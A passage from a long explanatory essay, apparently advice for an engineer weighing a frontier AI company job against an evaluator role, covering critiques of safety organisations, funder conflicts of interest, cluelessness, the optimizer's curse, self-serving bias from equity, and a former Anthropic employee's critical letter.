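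The critics compared Redwood's research output with its money and staff. Redwood had received about $21 million, nearly all of it from Open Philanthropy, and spent roughly a third running a shared office for other organisations. The critics calculated that its funding was 3.5 times that of an alignment centre at UC Berkeley, and did not think its output was 3.5 times as good. They found too few senior machine-learning researchers, a lot of unpublished work and a high rate of burnout. They also pointed out that a co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy sat on Redwood's board, which made it harder to rely on the funder's good opinion.

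Redwood's chief executive, Nate Thomas, accepted much of this. He agreed that output was too low and said Redwood's most important mistake so far was growing too quickly. He denied that his team had misunderstood the existing research before it began the adversarial training project, and thought the critics had overlooked Redwood's most significant work. One reader pointed out that he hadn't answered the points about senior staff or conflicts of interest. Steinhardt objected to the critics' method. He thought it would make any ambitious research programme look bad in its early years, because researchers are supposed to try things that others expect to fail, and every failure looks predictable afterwards.

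The critics were harsher about Conjecture, a for-profit company that had raised about $10 million from investors. They thought that all its published research together would not meet the standard of a workshop paper, that it had grown to at least 22 people before it had promising results, and that it had no clear plan for conflicts between profit and safety. They also alleged that it had misrepresented itself to funders and officials, but readers couldn't check this because the critics withheld the details to protect their sources. They recommended most other safety organisations over Conjecture as places to work. After readers objected, they described the few people for whom Conjecture might still be the best choice.

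Conjecture's leaders called the assessment a hit piece and declined to answer it line by line. They agreed that their research output had been weak, and said they had already written about this in public. They thought the critics were relying on outdated private discussions and ignoring the real danger, which was that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were trying to build superintelligence. The critics replied that more than 90% of their material came from public information and their own impressions.

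Readers also argued about whether such critiques should be anonymous. *Against anonymous hit pieces* called the practice an obvious route to abuse and asked the critics to disclose their conflicts of interest. A reader quoted in *Omega's Shortform*, where the critics posted under the name Omega, thought the critiques were healthy for the field but found the second one too personal. Anonymity probably made the critics franker, since funders and employers in this field know one another. It also meant an applicant couldn't tell whether the critics worked for a rival.

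An applicant can learn something from these exchanges about mentoring, management and likely output, particularly where the organisation conceded the point. But they are more than three years old, so she would have to ask how much has changed. They also don't show whether either organisation raised or lowered the risk of a catastrophe. A research group that spends $14 million and discovers little has an effect close to zero, unless it draws money and talent away from better groups or makes others overconfident.

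The critics came closest to asking whether an organisation raised or lowered risk overall when they discussed EleutherAI, a research collective that Conjecture's chief executive, Connor Leahy, had earlier helped to found. EleutherAI released large language models to the public so that more people could do safety research on them, and academics used them for valuable safety work. But the critics judged that EleutherAI had mostly failed at its safety goals and had instead sped up capabilities, because the founder of Stability AI, a well-funded new developer, recruited much of his first team there. Weighing these effects would require knowing how much of the safety research needed EleutherAI's models and whether Stability AI would have found its staff elsewhere.

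### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other member. *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that the funder expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. The funder thought that if very powerful AI arrived within about twenty years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups that worked only on reducing risk. The page also discloses that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two OpenAI researchers who advised the funder, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

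Critics objected within weeks. *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017) argued that OpenAI was getting a respected funder's endorsement as a safety project, which was more useful than cash. By its author's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

The funder was right that OpenAI would become extraordinarily important. But that importance increases any harm from the grant as well as any benefit, so it doesn't vindicate the grant. *Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* uses the grant as its main example of a well-meant act that may have increased the risk of extinction.

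People still disagree about what the grant changed. In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a defender of the grant who had reviewed messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky said there was effectively no chance that OpenAI's founding had depended on it. He thought that without it, OpenAI would most likely have raised money and created its for-profit company sooner. He said Karnofsky made space on the board for safety concerns, but that it was hard to establish what a board member changes and that he wasn't sure what he could legally share.

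A critic in the same discussion replied that this kind of research is partly luck. He compared it to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million each, where each ball has a 1% chance of being the breakthrough that attracts the next large investor. Thirty extra draws give a laboratory with no other money a 26% chance of a breakthrough, but they raise the chance only from 86.6% to 90.1% if the laboratory can already afford 200 draws. The grant's effect therefore depends on how much OpenAI could have raised elsewhere. The defender thought it could have raised plenty. He also rejected the analogy because, as a board member at another AI laboratory, he had seen investors respond to a good story and smaller milestones.

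Open Philanthropy had planned to ask after three years whether OpenAI was "a significant positive force for reducing potential risks". After nine years of evidence, people still disagree about the answer, even though OpenAI is one of the most closely watched companies in the world. An applicant to a small nonprofit will usually have far less evidence to judge by.

### How independent are the evaluators?

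Whether an evaluator avoids these problems depends partly on whether the companies it tests can influence what it reports. A company that disliked the last report could restrict the evaluator's access or invite another evaluator. To avoid this, staff may choose questions that the company won't mind, even if they never falsify a result. METR's finding in November about the pace of progress at Anthropic is evidence that METR will publish awkward results, but outsiders can't see which results an evaluator decided to leave out.

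A safety nonprofit can also depend on its funders. When Open Philanthropy explained its grant to OpenAI, it warned that an organisation which gets most of its funding from one source may become accountable mainly to that source. A nonprofit evaluator that refuses payment from AI companies could still rely on one or two philanthropists, and some philanthropists have friends, relatives or investments at those companies. Staff also move between organisations in the same small field. Joe Benton went to METR from Anthropic's safety team, and Ajeya Cotra went there after leading technical safety grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*. Such people know where to look for problems, but they may find it harder to think badly of former colleagues.

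Government institutes don't need a company's money, and a legislature can give them a legal right to test models. An institute without that right needs the companies' consent, just as a nonprofit does. Both kinds of institute answer to politicians, who may want to attract AI investment or may lose the next election. Karnofsky points out that giving a government more options isn't neutral, since nobody knows who will later hold power or what they will want. Before taking a job at such an institute, the engineer should find out whether it has a legal right to test models or depends on companies' consent, and whether a minister can stop it from publishing.

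Even a fully independent evaluator can do harm. In their reply to the anonymous critics, Conjecture's leaders complained that the Alignment Research Center's tests of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, had helped to "safety-wash" the model. The team that ran those tests later became METR. The complaint was that having the tests done made the release look more responsible than it was, not that the tests were dishonest. If officials and customers take "tested" to mean "safe", even an accurate report can make a dangerous release easier. An evaluator can reduce this risk by stating prominently what it did not test.

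### Worse than 51 to 49

In an interview for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin asked Karnofsky whether someone could be reasonably confident that a safety project would do good, say 60 to 40, or whether the odds were closer to 51 to 49. Karnofsky thought they were worse than 51 to 49. He expects that people will always overestimate how reliably good their actions are, and he accepts that his own overall effect may turn out to be negative.

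If an effect of size M has a 51% chance of being good and a 49% chance of being equally bad, its expected value is

0.51M − 0.49M = 0.02M

A project with a 51% chance of lowering the risk by 100 units and a 49% chance of raising it by 100 units lowers it by 2 units on average. At 60 to 40, the average reduction would be 20 units. These figures assume that the possible benefit and harm are the same size. If the harm is 5% larger, the expected value at 51 to 49 is 51 − 51.45 units, which is slightly below zero.

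If such low odds apply equally to both of the engineer's offers, they reduce the value of each by the same factor, so a job with three times the potential effect is still worth three times as much. The odds matter much more when she compares AI safety with something more predictable. Karnofsky says that people who want a smaller but reliably positive effect should consider farm animal welfare or global poverty.

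They also matter less for a whole field than for one person. Wiblin found it hard to believe that doubling all safety work would be only 51% likely to help, and Karnofsky agreed that noise falls as the number of projects grows. With 100 independent projects of equal size, each with a 51% chance of doing good, there is about a 54% chance that more of them help than harm. With 10,000 projects, the chance is about 98%. These figures hold only if the projects are independent, because projects that all rest on the same mistaken idea about how AI will develop will fail together.

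Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, its co-founder and president, which gives him a large financial stake in its success. The belief that everybody's work is about as likely to do harm as good is convenient for someone at a company that critics call harmful, because it makes the critics' own work look hardly safer. But it also weakens the case for his job, so it isn't simply self-defence.

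Karnofsky's judgement also concerns a very ambitious goal, improving the future over billions of years, and some of his doubts are about whether humans should stay in control of that future at all. He agreed that something like 60 to 40 becomes more reasonable as the goal gets smaller. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* opens with his estimate of a 49% chance that he is making things worse, but gives the time scale only in a footnote. Someone who only wants to lower the chance of a catastrophe in the next few decades can set many of his doubts aside, though not the ones about false reassurance or provoking the wrong person.

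### When there are no odds to give

Karnofsky still thinks the odds are slightly in his favour, but Jesse Clifton came to doubt that he could give any odds. Clifton was executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit that tries to prevent s-risks, meaning futures with suffering on an astronomical scale. In *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk* (2025), he announced that he was stepping down. For six years he had thought that work to reduce s-risks was the most important thing in the world, but arguments had increasingly convinced him that "we are clueless about the sign" of this work, meaning whether it does more good or more harm.

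The other researchers on the centre's conceptual team had reached a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not. Clifton's successors, Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor, took the arguments seriously and accepted that they were probably unaware of many important considerations, but they still thought the work should continue. Clifton moved partly into animal welfare funding, and admitted that cluelessness might undermine that choice too.

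The term comes from philosophy. Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, distinguishes simple cases from complex ones. Helping a stranger across the road is a simple case. It changes the timing of other people's days, and so perhaps which children they have, and one of those children could become a tyrant. But walking past could lead to a tyrant just as easily. Since a person has no reason to think a tyrant is more likely either way, they can treat these possibilities as cancelling out and help the stranger.

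In a complex case, a person has some reason to think that one act's unforeseen effects will tend to be much better than another's, some reason to think they will tend to be much worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. The evaluator's job offer could be such a case. The evaluator's reports may make companies more careful, but they may also reassure a public that ought to be worried. The engineer has evidence for both effects, so she can't assume that they cancel out.

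Some philosophers describe this state with a range of probabilities. Suppose the engineer can only narrow the chance that a job does good to between 40% and 60%. The job's expected value then lies anywhere between −0.2M and +0.2M. If she thought the chance was exactly 50%, any small extra benefit would make the job worth taking. With the range, an extra benefit of 0.05M moves the limits to −0.15M and +0.25M, so she still can't tell whether to take it. A little more good evidence doesn't help her, which distinguishes cluelessness from very thin odds.

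One reply is that she should pick a probability anyway, because she has to accept or decline the offer and either way she acts as though she had odds. Trammell (2019), in *Simplifying cluelessness*, acknowledges that many people don't see the point of ranges of probabilities, and sets out a version of the problem without them. Yim, in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, so the problem extends to everyday acts such as helping the stranger.

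Another reply is to ignore the distant future. A commenter on Clifton's announcement thought that an act's effects over the first hundred years or so approximate its total effect well. Ignoring later effects would remove the strangest considerations, but a catastrophe from AI might happen well within a hundred years, so the engineer's question about the evaluator would remain.

*Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety* recommends spreading effort over several causes and moral views. A reader pointed out that this works only for someone who thinks each cause is at least slightly more likely to help than to harm. Someone who is truly clueless about a cause has no reason to support it or its opposite. The author conceded that he felt clueless about AI safety, and that if the same were true of every cause, he had no answer for anyone who judges acts by their consequences.

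The most useful reply for the engineer is that cluelessness is worse on some questions than on others. She may have no idea whether a frontier company's growth is good for the world and still be fairly confident that protecting its models from theft helps. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* argues that experienced people can often give specific reasons why a particular project is unlikely to work, even when nobody can prove that another one will. Once she has ruled out the weak options, she can follow Karnofsky's usual advice and choose by personal fit among those that could plausibly be the best.

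### Why the best-looking employer tends to disappoint

The more employers someone compares, the more they are likely to overrate the one that looks best. If the engineer assesses ten equally good organisations, her estimates may be right on average, but each contains a random error with a standard deviation of, say, one unit. She will prefer the organisation with the highest estimate, which is the one she has overrated most. On average, it will look about 1.5 units better than it is.

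James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. *Optimizer's curse* reproduces their example of three equal options, where the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations. It grows with the number of options:

| Equally good employers compared | How much the best-looking one is overrated (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
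| 20 | 1.87 |

The disappointment is smaller when some employers really are much better than others, because the best-looking employer is then more likely to be the best one. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed this in *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* after fixing an error in their original simulation.

If all ten are equally good, the engineer loses nothing by choosing the wrong one. The mistake hurts her when she compares the winner with something she knows better, such as her present job, or when she asks whether it does any good at all. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move every estimate towards the average:

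Corrected estimate = average + [s² / (s² + e²)] × (first estimate − average)

Here s is the standard deviation of the employers' true values and e is the standard deviation of her errors. Gelman (2026) notes in *The optimizer's curse* that he and his colleagues published a similar analysis with the same family of statistical methods a year after Smith and Winkler.

Suppose the engineer believes that the average employer on her list adds 1 unit of risk, that true values vary by about 1 unit, and that her errors are about 2 units. One company looks as though it reduces risk by 3 units, which is 4 units better than the average. The correction shrinks that gap to a fifth of its size, or 0.8 units, so her best estimate is now that the company adds 0.2 units of risk. Her estimate changed only because she allowed for how unreliable it was, not because she learned anything new about the company.

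Estimates of secretive employers need the largest correction, because outsiders make larger errors about them. Suppose ten employers are equally good, and a candidate's typical error is 1 unit for nine of them and 3 units for the tenth. The tenth will rank first about 31% of the time instead of 10%. It will rank last just as often, but she won't be considering its offer in those cases.

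## How pay, colleagues and loyalty affect the judgement

The correction for the optimizer's curse deals with random errors, which are as likely to make an employer look too bad as too good. The engineer also needs to allow for errors that mostly go in one direction. If she asks only people who work for the company, and the company is offering her a lot of money, her estimate will probably be too favourable however many of them she asks.

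### Whom she can ask

A frontier company's staff know it best, but many of them joined because they already thought well of it. In a made-up example, 1,000 qualified people consider working for a company, and 400 of them think it is good for the world. Half of those 400 take a job there, and so do a tenth of the other 600. The staff are then 200 believers and 60 doubters, so 77% of them think the company is good, compared with 40% of the people who considered joining. If half of the doubters and a tenth of the believers later leave, the share rises to 86%, although nobody has changed their mind.

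Something like this probably happened at Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that the founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders took safety too lightly and couldn't be trusted with such a powerful technology. So Anthropic exists partly because its founders had a low opinion of OpenAI. Most of the early employees came from the AI safety community, but the company now has more than 5,000 employees, who probably have more varied reasons for being there.

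Staff also know things that outsiders don't, so their good opinion of the company is some evidence in its favour. But the engineer should give more weight to the facts they report, such as how much computing power a team received, than to their opinion. She also shouldn't assume that they all agree. Colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly supported Jacob Coxon, which Nolan points out was a change from earlier resignations.

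### Experiments on self-serving judgement

A financial interest can change what people believe as well as what they say. In the 1990s Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues gave pairs of students the same documents from a lawsuit based on a real Texas trial, in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One student in each pair played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Before they bargained, each privately predicted what a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy. On average the plaintiffs predicted about $14,500 more than the defendants.

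In a 1995 version, the researchers varied when the students learned their roles. When students knew their roles before reading the documents, their predictions differed by about $18,600, and 28% of pairs failed to settle, which cost both students money. When they read the documents first, the gap was about $6,900 and 6% failed to settle. The roles seem to have influenced how the students read the evidence.

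Professional training doesn't remove the effect. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Max Bazerman, Loewenstein and Don Moore describe giving 139 professional auditors five ambiguous accounting cases. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them were about 30% more likely to approve its accounts than those who imagined working for an outside investor. In a related experiment, students valued a fictional company while acting as auditors for its buyer or its seller. The researchers then offered to pay them for private estimates close to those of impartial experts, but the seller's auditors still valued the company about 30% higher than the buyer's auditors did. In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Bazerman concluded from similar experiments that people believed their own biased assessments.

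These results indicate the direction of the bias in the engineer's decision but not its size, because nobody can convert a gap of $18,600 into percentage points on p, the probability that the company's success is good for the world. The evidence about a frontier company is at least as ambiguous as the evidence about a road accident, and she has far more money at stake. No judge will ever announce the right answer, so she will get less correction than a lawyer or auditor does. However, the students had about an hour and no reputation to protect, whereas she can take weeks and ask critics. The researchers also assigned the roles at random, while an employee chooses hers, perhaps for good reasons.

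The same bias does more damage in some jobs than in others. In the earlier example, the safety researcher should accept if p was above 25% and the sales manager if it was above 75%. If the offers biased both of their estimates from 60% to 80%, the researcher would accept either way, but the sales manager would take a job he should have declined. People whose work matters mainly through the company's success therefore have the most reason to distrust their own favourable opinion of it. The researcher has to watch for overrating her own project instead.

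### Should a safety employee accept shares?

Shares make up a large part of the pay at these companies. When Carlsmith announced his move to Anthropic, he said he would try to keep his finances comfortable enough that he could afford to leave or to see the shares lose value. He acknowledged that the shares might still distort his incentives. A reader asked why he would accept shares at all. Carlsmith would help design Claude's character, and the reader thought someone in that job should not stand to lose a huge sum by concluding that further training or release was unsafe.

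An Anthropic employee who held shares replied that they hardly affected his decisions. When he argued inside the company for something commercially costly, he didn't notice himself thinking about the shares' value. Another reader objected that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee agreed that he was biased "in a ton of ways", but thought that his friends, his secure and prestigious job and the pleasure of being in the know mattered far more than the shares. The auditing experiments support the reader's point that people can be biased even when they sincerely believe their own judgement, but they don't show whether money or colleagues have the larger effect.

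Others made the same comparison, arguing that having friends and colleagues who all believe the same thing probably distorts judgement more than equity does. One participant went further and concluded that an employee should both decline equity and have a plan for resisting colleagues' influence, adding that pessimists about AI need such a plan too.

The strongest reason for accepting shares was that the money could go to charity. One employee had made a legally binding pledge to donate half of his shares. Another said that Anthropic matches donations of up to half of a relatively early employee's shares three to one, and donations of up to a quarter of a later employee's shares one to one. A critic replied that the money is useless if the world ends before anyone spends it.

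A pledge also removes less of the conflict of interest than it seems to. Suppose an early employee has shares worth $4 million and pledges half of them to charity. The company adds $6 million, so the charities can expect $8 million. If the shares and the match both lose half their value, she loses $1 million of her own and the charities lose $4 million. If she cares about those charities, she still has a strong reason to want the share price to rise.

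Participants also disagreed about how shares affect an employee's credibility. Colleagues might listen more closely to someone who argues for caution even though it goes against his own financial interest. Outsiders find it harder to tell where that interest lies, and many already assume that companies talk about extinction because it is good for business.

Carlsmith accepted that the conflict could bias his judgement and that, even if it didn't, what was best for him might differ from what was best for the world. But he didn't want to turn the money down casually, because it would let him donate, pay for his own projects, change careers, help his family and perhaps raise children. He was open about giving weight to his own interests as well as the world's. His provisional plan was to accept the shares, keep discussing the question with colleagues and friends, and sell or give up the shares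 if he later decided he should.

He was also unsure what rule would be best for everyone. A company could remove this conflict without a pay cut by paying its safety staff the same total in cash. Expecting them to give up shares without compensation would make safety jobs less attractive than capabilities jobs, particularly to able researchers who care about both safety and money.

Carlsmith's plan is reasonable for someone who would notice that his judgement had changed, but such a change is hard to notice. Caution doesn't always cost shareholders money. On the day Anthropic announced its training delay, its share price rose enough to earn an employee with $1 million of shares about $159,000. Leaving the race altogether would very probably lower the share price, and whether to leave is the decision Carlsmith most hopes Anthropic would make well.

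### What happens after joining

Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted for its review of these jobs warned that employees' views can change simply because of the people around them. 80,000 Hours thinks a complete reversal is unlikely at a company that takes the risks at least somewhat seriously. It also points out that colleagues may have good arguments, so a new employee who changes her mind may be correcting a mistake.

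Ivan Vendrov's *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026) is an example of how hard it can be to tell the difference. It covers October 2022 to May 2023, when he was a junior employee. He wrote little down at the time and warns that his account leans towards emotionally intense moments, because he remembers them more clearly and can share them without violating the spirit of his confidentiality agreements. He says he is not describing what Anthropic is like.

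Vendrov was leaning towards a two-month contract at OpenAI until one of Anthropic's founders told him that serious people in Washington trusted him. Vendrov now thinks that was when he decided to join Anthropic. A recruiter then asked him to pledge two-thirds of his shares to charity, as all the founders had. He said yes, unsure whether the offer depended on his answer.

By November he had doubts. He had expected to help decide how the company would use its models for good, but found that it had already made most of those decisions in favour of uses that would bring in revenue, such as automating customer support. He couldn't see how the company's approach to alignment would work for much stronger systems. But his colleagues were brilliant, the leaders responded well to criticism, and he knew he was too fond of his own theories, so he set his doubts aside. In December a friend told him he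 was obviously unhappy. He agreed, but still felt he couldn't win any of the arguments. Losing an argument to a brilliant colleague is some evidence of being wrong, but it is weaker evidence when the colleague has had years to prepare the case and nobody nearby is preparing the opposing case.

### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until about September 2026, first training models to use computers and later leading an internal research infrastructure team. He left partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he argues that the company's good intentions are part of the problem.

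He believes Anthropic began with a sincere idea that the world would be safer if the people building very powerful AI understood its risks and would make sacrifices to avoid them. But if employees think their company is more likely than its rivals to do good, keeping it ahead seems altruistic. It then becomes easier to justify compromises on safety and very hard to make decisions that might let a rival get ahead.

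Zarkesh thinks this explains how Anthropic's strategy changed. The company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. Later it planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually it came to see progress towards AI that improves itself as desirable. He also blames competition for Anthropic dropping its pledge to pause and reversing its decision to end zero data retention, an arrangement under which a company doesn't keep certain customers' data.

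In his letter, Zarkesh praises Anthropic's alignment research, its work with politicians and its efforts to make the risks widely known. He counts the outside evaluators, the delayed training run and the transfer of researchers to safety work as meaningful sacrifices. He still finds the company's overall effect hard to justify. He thinks Anthropic has sped up the race by advancing the frontier, putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, and helping Chinese developers, who can train their models on the outputs of stronger ones. He also thinks its hostility towards its competitors and China has made cooperation harder.

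He says an incentive connects these harms. Anthropic justifies its speed largely by saying it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. That justification weakens as its rivals look better, so its staff have a reason to keep thinking badly of them, especially OpenAI and Sam Altman. Zarkesh thinks the incentive is also personal, because people who see themselves as altruists find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work does harm, and thinking better of a rival forces them to. He questioned Anthropic's effect on the world while he worked there, but he "didn't fully appreciate the extent" of his motivated reasoning until he left.

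Zarkesh's main example is from November, when OpenAI published figures on how well its base models predict text and proposed using such figures as part of a shared way to limit the pace of progress. Companies normally guard these figures closely, and Zarkesh calls their release an olive branch. He concedes that OpenAI may favour this measure because it suits OpenAI, and that it is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. He worries that Anthropic could find a reasonable objection to any such mechanism and be unable to tell whether the objection came from its own commercial interest.

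新浪科技's *研究者离职后公开信爆火* (2026) covers the later passages of the letter. Dario Amodei's essay of about 4,000 words on slowing the frontier gave OpenAI's disclosure one sentence, which Zarkesh found dismissive, though he allows that Amodei may have fair concerns about the method. He similarly complains that an essay by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, didn't respond to Anthropic's proposals. He admits that he used to judge Altman too harshly. IT之家's *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (2026) reports that he described Anthropic's culture as a "hive mind" while he was there. The letter ends by urging his former colleagues to talk to people elsewhere in the industry, and he hopes that Amodei and Altman will talk to each other more.

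Before the letter circulated, an Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to start "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision, which is the closest thing to a reply. Amodei comes closer to Zarkesh's point in his essay, where, according to 新浪科技, he acknowledged that being ahead helps Anthropic raise the industry's standards but also speeds the industry up.

Zarkesh has identified a reason to distrust Anthropic employees' opinions of OpenAI, but those opinions may still be right. OpenAI's exit agreements and its promise of computing power to its superalignment team are facts no matter who mentions them. The engineer can check for the bias by asking staff how they interpret similar acts by different companies. Anthropic's training delay and OpenAI's disclosure were both voluntary. Each company gave something up, and each may also have benefited. An employee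 who considers one act sincere and the other a tactic should be able to explain the difference.

### What makes leaving hard

High pay can keep people in a job after they have stopped believing in it. 80,000 Hours reports that some people at frontier companies don't leave as soon as they think they should, and that pay packages often reward staying, at least for the first few years. Suppose the engineer's offer includes $1.2 million in shares, a quarter of which become hers each year. If she resigns after one year, she gives up $900,000. Facing that loss, she has a strong motive to find the latest safety plan convincing.

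She could lose friends as well as money if she resigned. After a few years, many of her friends may work at the company, and resigning over safety implies a criticism of their work. She may also feel that she is abandoning a team that needs her. This loyalty can be admirable, and a safety team may achieve more if its members stay through disagreements. It becomes a bias when she treats what she owes her colleagues as evidence that the company is good for the world.

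### Critics and people who quit have biases too

In the lawsuit experiments, the defendants had as much reason to misjudge the case as the plaintiffs. People outside the frontier companies likewise have friends, incomes and reputations that depend on what they believe. A researcher at a nonprofit whose funders and colleagues all consider the companies reckless would risk her funding and reputation if she decided that one of the companies was doing good. She also has a reason not to conclude that the danger is small, because her job might not exist if it were. A group that evaluates AI models needs the companies' cooperation, but it also needs people to believe that AI is dangerous enough to require testing.

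The critics quoted in the press have interests of their own. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company "most likely" to get everyone killed. Adler co-founded an organisation that sets safety standards for AI companies, and demand for its work depends partly on people not trusting the companies to set their own. The researchers he knows are also a selected group, as Anthropic's staff are.

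Public criticism can bring a very large audience, which can give a critic a reason to sound certain, much as owning shares can give an employee a reason to be optimistic. Coxon's posts about his resignation reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune (2026), and in November he spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters. A person who becomes known for a warning will find it harder to say later that it was exaggerated. This is no reason to think Coxon was insincere.

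People who quit also need to believe they were right, because they have given up money, status and friends and it would be painful to find that this was a mistake. Zarkesh says he became more convinced after hundreds of conversations with people at other AI companies, in AI safety and in the media. Those conversations may have freed him from Anthropic's assumptions, or he may have picked up the assumptions of his new contacts, who had their own reasons to welcome a critic of Anthropic. His account fits both explanations, and it would be stronger evidence against the company if he had written down what he believed before he left and what each conversation changed.

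The engineer can't assume that the two sets of biases cancel out, because she doesn't know which is larger. She can look for statements that go against the speaker's interest. Carlsmith concludes that Anthropic does more good than harm, and Zarkesh concludes that it doesn't. Carlsmith's admission that the company might help to cause human extinction and Zarkesh's praise for its sacrifices are more informative than their conclusions. A former employee who criticises the company while still holding shares is also speaking against a financial interest.

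### What helps

Knowing about the bias is not enough to reduce it. When Babcock, Loewenstein and their colleagues told students about it before they bargained, the students' predictions did not move closer together. The students seem to have assumed that only the other side would be biased. In another version, the researchers also asked the students to list the weaknesses of their own case, and the gap between the predictions fell from about $21,800 to about $4,700. The share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%.

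The engineer can copy this with very little effort. Before she accepts, and preferably before she learns what the company would pay, she should write down her estimate of p, her reasons for it and the best arguments against the option she prefers. If she prefers the evaluator, she should list its weaknesses just as carefully.

The note becomes more useful a year later. If she joined the company with p at 50% and now puts it at 80%, her odds have risen from 1:1 to 4:1. She should then be able to point to something she has seen that is four times as likely if the company is good for the world as if it isn't. A cancelled product or an overruled executive might qualify. If she can name only that her colleagues are thoughtful and kind, which she would probably have found either way, most of the change came from being around them.

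Friends outside the company can notice changes that she misses, as Vendrov's friend noticed that he was unhappy. They help most if they disagree with one another. If they all work for AI safety nonprofits, they will protect her from the company's assumptions but not from their own. One or two people who know her well and have no stake in AI may be more useful than another expert.

Savings make it easier to act on a doubt, and perhaps also to admit having one. Someone in the discussion of Carlsmith's move gave $550,000 a year as a typical Anthropic offer to a mid-level engineer. If the company pays her that and the evaluator would pay $250,000 (an invented figure), she could live as though she earned the lower salary, then move to the evaluator without selling a house. Savings don't help with the loss of friends or status.

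Declining shares removes the largest financial conflict, but she would still have a salary to protect. She could ask for more cash instead or, at a listed company, sell shares as soon as the rules allow. Either would reduce her exposure to the share price without a large pay cut. Pledging shares is less effective for the reason given above, though it still reduces what she would personally lose. The case for declining shares is strongest for people who decide whether a model is safe enough to train or release, because many others rely on their judgement, and weaker for a junior engineer with no say in those decisions.

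Disclosing a conflict of interest helps less than people expect. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had advisers help other people guess the value of a jar of coins. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20 if their incentive was secret and about $24 if they had to disclose it, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. When an employee mentions his shares before praising the company, the engineer should still ask what facts the praise is based on.

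## How people in the field try to reach agreement

The engineer can also ask people who have thought about frontier companies longer than she has. If twelve of them tell her to join the evaluator, she learns something only if they know facts she doesn't, or reason better about the facts she has. Their verdict alone is hard to use, because she can't tell whether all twelve looked into the company or one did and the rest believed him. People in AI safety have tried to do better than a head count through structured conversations, forecasting exercises, surveys and public statements.

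### Double crux

*Double crux* (Sabien, 2017) describes a technique that the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, developed for two people who disagree. They look for a second statement that they also disagree about and that is crucial to both of their conclusions. An ordinary crux might change only one person's mind, but a double crux would change one person's mind if it were true and the other's if it were false, so both have a reason to find out.

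Suppose she is inclined to accept the frontier company's offer, but her friend Tomas, who works at a nonprofit, thinks she shouldn't. They start by asking whether she would reduce the risk more over the next two years on the company's instruction-following team or at the evaluator, because "Is the company good?" is too vague.

Each then looks for a crux. The engineer believes the company would delay a release if its tests showed danger, and she would decline the offer if she stopped believing it. Tomas wouldn't change his mind even if she were right, because her work would improve a cautious company's product too. He is bothered that the team's results probably go straight into products. If they mostly helped the company decide which models were safe to release, he would tell her to take the job. The engineer realises that she would choose the evaluator if he were right about the products,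 so they have found a double crux.

Before investigating, each imagines being proved wrong on this point and checks whether they would really concede the argument. The engineer admits that the salary would still tempt her, which is useful to know but doesn't affect the risk. They agree to look at the team's last ten projects. Team members tell her that six improved the product, three influenced a decision about a release and one had no effect. Tomas thinks this settles the matter. The engineer thinks three release decisions could easily outweigh six product improvements. Their disagreement is now much narrower, and they can continue from there.

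The evidence that the technique works is thin. In the original post, *Double Crux*, Sabien described the concept as fairly settled but its execution as "somewhat in flux", and he labelled his later handbook version "Preliminary/tentative". Dan, a colleague at the centre, listed disagreements where he expected the technique to be especially useful. One, close to the engineer's problem, was between two effective altruists about whether it is better to do good directly through one's job or to earn money and donate it. But his examples pair people who already have a lot in common, such as two co-founders of a startup. People who disagree about what counts as good evidence may trace their dispute back to that and get no further. Some of the benefit may also come from giving both people a goal other than winning.

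### Eight weeks of argument about extinction

A larger experiment tested whether people who search for cruxes end up agreeing. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 and published the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group were experts on AI risk recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions, and the other two were experts on AI risk.

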